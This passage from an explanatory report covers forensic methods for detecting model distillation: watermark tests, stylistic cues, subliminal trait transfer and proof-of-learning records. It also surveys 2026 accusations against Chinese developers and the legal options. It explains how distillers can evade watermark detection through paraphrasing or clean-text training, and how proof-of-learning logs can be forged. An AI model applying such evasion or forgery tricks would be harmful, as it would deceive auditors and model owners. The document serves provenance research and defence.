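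1. It collects the suspect's answers and calculates their average gradient, which is the change to the probe's weights that would make the answers more likely.
2. It does the same for teacher text marked with the real key, and for teacher text marked with each of 999 decoy keys.
3. It removes the 100 main directions found in text from unrelated models, because these reflect the task and ordinary language.
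4. It calculates the cosine similarity between the suspect's gradient and each key's gradient, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

The third step matters because the shared part is much larger than the key's effect. Suppose the gradients have three numbers, the first of which reflects the task. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1, 0.2), the real key's is (10, 1, 0) and a decoy's is (10, 0, 1). The suspect's similarity is 0.9998 to the real key and 0.992 to the decoy. Without the first number, the similarities are 0.98 and 0.20.

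The p-value comes from this rank, so it cannot fall below 1/1,000. It is exact for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' test, except that random keys replace random orders of hidden units. An innocent model is therefore no more likely to be flagged if it writes much like the teacher.

Chang and colleagues trained 50 students for each of 24 architectures, 1,200 in all, on watermarked maths solutions from a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. They repeated this for watermarks that depend on the previous one, two or three tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students for one-token watermarks, 66% for two and 45% for three, compared with 29%, 12% and 1% for the 2024 token count. WM-Basin can be used without knowing the student's architecture, and a probe from a different model family usually worked nearly as well as one from the same family.

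They attribute most misses to students that failed to learn the task. Failure to learn cannot fully explain the misses, because Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the GSM8K problems in the three-token setting, yet WM-Basin detected only 24% of its students.

The next table shows the share of Qwen2.5-3B students detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The paraphrasing rows are based on only 15 to 20 students each, and the reinforcement learning row on 20.

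| Condition | WM-Basin, one token | WM-Basin, three tokens | Token count, one token | Token count, three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99% | 43% | 9% |
| Teacher text at low temperature (0.5) | 100% | 51% | 7% | 2% |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | 100% | 99% | 50% | 7% |
| Mild paraphrasing before training | 100% | 70% | 13% | 5% |
| Moderate paraphrasing before training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
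| Later reinforcement learning on maths | 100% | 93% | 42% | 0% |
| Later training on unmarked reasoning | 1% | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Test prompts about code instead of maths | 5% | 4% | 19% | 2% |

Paraphrasing is the most serious weakness because it hides the mark without making the student less accurate. Students trained on paraphrased solutions scored above 77% on GSM8K, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. A thief could also hide the mark by training the student further on clean text. An investigator with the weights and the exact text the students had learned from could still detect the mark in most of these students, but an owner rarely has that text.

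The test must also cover the subject that the student learned from the teacher. A company that sells a general model might have to test many subjects and then correct its p-values for the number of tests.

WM-Basin gives some protection against mistaking incidental exposure for distillation. With the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training solutions carried the mark, and it detected over 90% of students when at least 75% did. A positive result therefore suggests that marked text made up much of the student's later training. But a thief can avoid detection by mixing in enough text from other sources or by changing few weights. WM-Basin detected 16% of students fine-tuned at rank 16 and 100% of those fine-tuned at rank 512.

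The key also distinguishes teachers better than style does, because different owners use unrelated keys. WM-Basin also worked with SynthID, detecting 96% of 50 students in the three-token setting at a false-positive rate of 1%. SynthID, like the default scheme, preserves the teacher's token probabilities, so it should reduce quality only slightly. But a positive result doesn't show who collected the text. The test would flag a developer who trained on a public dataset of marked replies just as it would flag one who queried the teacher.

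### Names, style and shared errors

Accusations of distillation often start with a simple observation, such as a chatbot introducing itself as another company's model. Such an introduction is weak evidence, because the web contains many conversations in which chatbots give their names, and a model can learn to repeat a famous one. The absence of the teacher's name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a careful thief can delete it from the training text or supply a different name in the system prompt.

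To judge a sign of distillation, an investigator would need to know how often undistilled models show it. If students of a teacher gave the teacher's name in 30% of conversations and other models of the same age did so in 10%, one such reply would only triple the odds of distillation. Asking the same model again would add less evidence than it seems to, because its replies are not independent evidence about how it was trained.

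Writing style is also unreliable evidence of distillation. Rawat and colleagues looked for characteristic phrases in 200 maths answers from each of several models. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33%, and the QwQ preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. Any model could pick up these habits from public examples, and a developer can suppress them by giving the teacher model different formatting instructions.

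o1 and o3 also have a less visible habit of using many special characters, such as typographic bullets. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much the suspect model's loss rose relative to the reference model's. The increase was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students of o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected link to o1. For R1 it was 0.94. But the result depends heavily on the reference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. R1's reference was also a much older and smaller model, so R1's large increase may partly reflect general changes in how newer models write. Rawat and colleagues treat the measure as a cue that needs other evidence.

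Shared errors are more informative if they are rare, so Stemma, the test based on wrong exam answers, ignores common ones. But Stemma is designed for derived models, and a student trained on a teacher's maths solutions may not have learned the teacher's mistakes in history. Two models may also share errors because their developers independently used the same faulty dataset. It would be much stronger evidence if the student repeated an invented fact that appears in the teacher's replies but nowhere on the public web.

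### Subliminal learning

A student model can also inherit a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers called this subliminal learning. The trait usually did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

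A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an owner gives a teacher some trait by making a small change Δ to its starting weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small training step to reduce its squared difference from those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

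Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the result can be negative.

Deleting a teacher's name and opinions from its text may not remove every trace of the teacher. An owner could give a teacher a harmless but unusual preference and later look for it in suspect models, even ones trained only on code or numbers from the teacher. The owner would still have to check how often unrelated models have the same preference.

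If two companies both start from Qwen2.5-7B, weight tests cannot show whether one company's model learned from the other's, because the weights will match either way. An inherited preference could help by providing evidence that it did. This is much less useful to the owner of a closed model, because a competitor without access to that model's weights has to start its student from different ones, and the preference is then unlikely to pass through unrelated text. The watermarks that Chang and colleagues tested do not have this limitation, since students from several other model families absorbed them.

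## Training records and access logs as evidence

A test on two models can show that they are related without showing which came first or whether anyone gave permission. Investigators usually need records from outside the models to answer those questions. For example, if a developer can prove that its matching checkpoint existed before the other company began training, the developer cannot have copied it from that company.

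Both sides of a dispute may hold useful records. Upstage answered the accusation over Solar Open partly with its training logs and checkpoints. The American accusations of distillation against Chinese companies in 2026 rely instead on query logs kept by the owners of the teacher models.

### What an accused developer can show

A loss curve should start high if training began from random weights. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss is close to log *v*, where *v* is the vocabulary size, or 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A model that starts from another model's weights usually begins at around 2 or 3 on ordinary text. However, a stolen model's loss would also start near log *v* if the developer gave it a new tokenizer and set the new embeddings to zero, as Zhang and Goldstein did with a small Qwen model. The loss would then probably fall much faster than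 in a run from random weights. A developer could also fabricate the loss curve, since it is only a list of numbers.

Checkpoints are harder to fake because each one has to follow from the one before. But someone who fine-tunes a stolen model also has real checkpoints and a real loss curve from the fine-tuning, so the record has to go back to the random starting weights.

An investigator can use the training-order test from Kuditipudi's group to check a claimed data order against the model. The SeedPrints test might similarly help check claimed starting weights.

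### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and others turned such records into a formal procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves checkpoints, notes which data came between them, and records settings such as the learning rate. A verifier, such as a regulator, later reruns parts of the training to see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition as

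*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is a checkpoint, *x*ᵢ is the data used after it, *g* is the training procedure, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance. The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round differently, so even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights.

Suppose a model has one weight *w* and predicts *y* as *wx*, with a loss of ½(*wx* − *y*)². The gradient is *x*(*wx* − *y*). If *w* is 1 and the training example is *x* = 1, *y* = 3, the gradient is −2, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.2. A verifier who repeats the step also gets 1.2, so the entry passes.

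Saving the weights after every training step takes too much storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so 500,000 steps would fill 7 petabytes. Developers therefore usually save the weights only once every *k* steps, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains. With *k* = 1,000, the total falls to 7 terabytes.

A thief has only the final weights and must invent a path to them from a random start. The scheme works only if inventing this path takes at least as much compute as honest training, but the tolerance, ε, allows a forgery that takes little compute. The thief draws a straight line from some random weights to the stolen ones and places checkpoints along it, each at most ε/2 from the last. The thief then looks for training data with such small gradients that a rerun moves the weights by at most ε/2. Every rerun then ends within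 ε of the next checkpoint and passes. If the stolen weights are 100 units from the random start and ε is 1, the thief needs only 200 steps.

Rui Zhang and others forged proofs with specially altered training data in 2021. The 2022 paper presents forgeries that need less computation and work under a wider range of verification settings. A stricter tolerance would make forgery harder but would also reject more genuine records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that several checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance.

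A developer can also keep the real checkpoints and lie about the data. In the one-weight model, the example *x* = 2, *y* = 3 has a gradient of 2 · (2 − 3) = −2, the same as the original example. A log that lists it instead would pass with no error. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls this forgeability. A developer who had trained on a teacher's replies could try to find other text that produces almost the same updates and list that instead.

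Newer schemes require developers to commit to more in advance. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers fix their random seed before training, in a way others can check later. Their verifier also tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on. In their experiments, these checks caught every forgery known at the time.

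Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee because a zero-knowledge proof can show that every calculation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and others produced such proofs for an image network with 10 million weights, at about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, 500,000 steps would take 14 years, and language models have far more weights. These proofs also would not show who wrote the training text.

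### What the accusers have published

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies there must use intermediaries or disguise their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

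Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it used the metadata to trace them to individual researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. These details make a mistaken attribution less likely, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the logs. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, according to TechInformed.

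Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the replies |
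| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | The same, for selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted and cleaned Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
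| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot's averages about 250,000 if it covers all three months.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It lists the models each company allegedly targeted but does not explain how the agencies know.

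Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used 12 listed sources, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train later versions of V3, but not within the period the agencies give.

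Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a test of an accused company's model. The advisory pairs teacher models with student models, such as Claude Fable 5 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, but does not compare their outputs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes the rest of the advisory as a list of tactics, warning signs in usage data, and defences.

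Anthropic is well placed to run such a test because it has Claude's hidden reasoning and can download any accused model with public weights. The reference-based test of Rawat and colleagues needed that kind of reasoning data to identify R1 as a teacher. Anthropic's text watermark would not help with the July allegations, because it marks only text from models released since August.

### Queries, training and abilities

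These accusations combine three claims: that a company queried the teacher, that it trained on the replies, and that this training explains its model's abilities. The published evidence is strongest for the first claim, but intermediaries can make it unclear who sent the queries. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company that buys transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may not appear in the logs at all.

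The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) says Alibaba had also not commented in June, when Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused it. China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that an earlier ministry statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

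Queries alone do not prove training, because a company can also use Claude's replies to serve customers, grade another model's answers or clean data. Anthropic says that most of the 3 million exchanges it linked to Zhipu over ten days were for cleaning data. It states as fact that Alibaba trained three Qwen versions on Claude's replies, but does not explain how it reached that conclusion. It also alleges that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation code and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests are a more direct sign of training and would be strong evidence if Anthropic published them.

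Testimony can also establish that a model was trained on another model's output, with no need to test either one. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

The case of Kimi K3 is less clear. On 22 July, six days after the model's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it, according to PC Watch. But Anthropic's September report says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It says Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The government may have other information, but Anthropic's report does not support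 the claim about Fable.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had been public for only about two weeks when K3 came out. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him joking that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The timing makes it implausible that Fable's replies shaped most of K3's training, but it does not rule out a final round of fine-tuning, since Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of student models trained on about 1,000 replies. Anthropic also says that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

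Moonshot's alleged forwarding also complicates testing Kimi through its online service. If the service passed a test question to Claude, the reply would resemble Claude's whether or not Kimi had learned anything from Claude. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

Evidence that a student model gained its abilities from training on a teacher model's replies is the hardest to get. The best evidence would be a comparison between two versions of the student, one trained with those replies and one without. Only the student's developer could easily make that comparison.

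The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they affected a model's abilities, because a small amount of reasoning text late in training can have far more effect than the same amount of web text. At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The 151 million attributed to Alibaba would come to about 300 billion. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

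The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Just Security cites a more cautious view from the Brookings Institution, that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach American performance with much less computing power. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" better describes what developers now do. His *How distillation is used today* adds that strong open models can now replace Claude or GPT as teachers. Skill in reasoning or coding is therefore weak evidence that a student learned from a particular closed model.

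### Contract, trade secrets and copyright

Contract law offers the most direct claim against distillation. Anthropic says the February campaigns broke its terms of service, and the three agencies describe the later ones similarly. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that opened accounts would be easier to sue for breach than one that bought transcripts from a reseller.

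China's Commerce Ministry objects to the contracts' "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It also accuses the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The comparison does not account for permission. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use.

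Trade-secret law fits stolen weights better than replies used for distillation, though weights are no longer secret once their owner publishes them. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, forbids acquiring a secret by improper means such as theft or misrepresentation, but it allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. A company accused of distillation could argue that learning from a model's replies is reverse engineering. The model's owner could cite false identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning as improper means. A developer who claims independent derivation would need training records like those described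 above.

Copyright does little to protect the owner of a teacher model. Shen quotes several experts who noted that a model's output is not copyrighted. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, so a company would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote alone. The same requirement makes the copyright status of weights uncertain, because a training algorithm sets their values.

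The US government can also act without going to court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 July that the government would consider sanctions and trade blacklisting where distillation crosses "the line into IP theft", and China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures.
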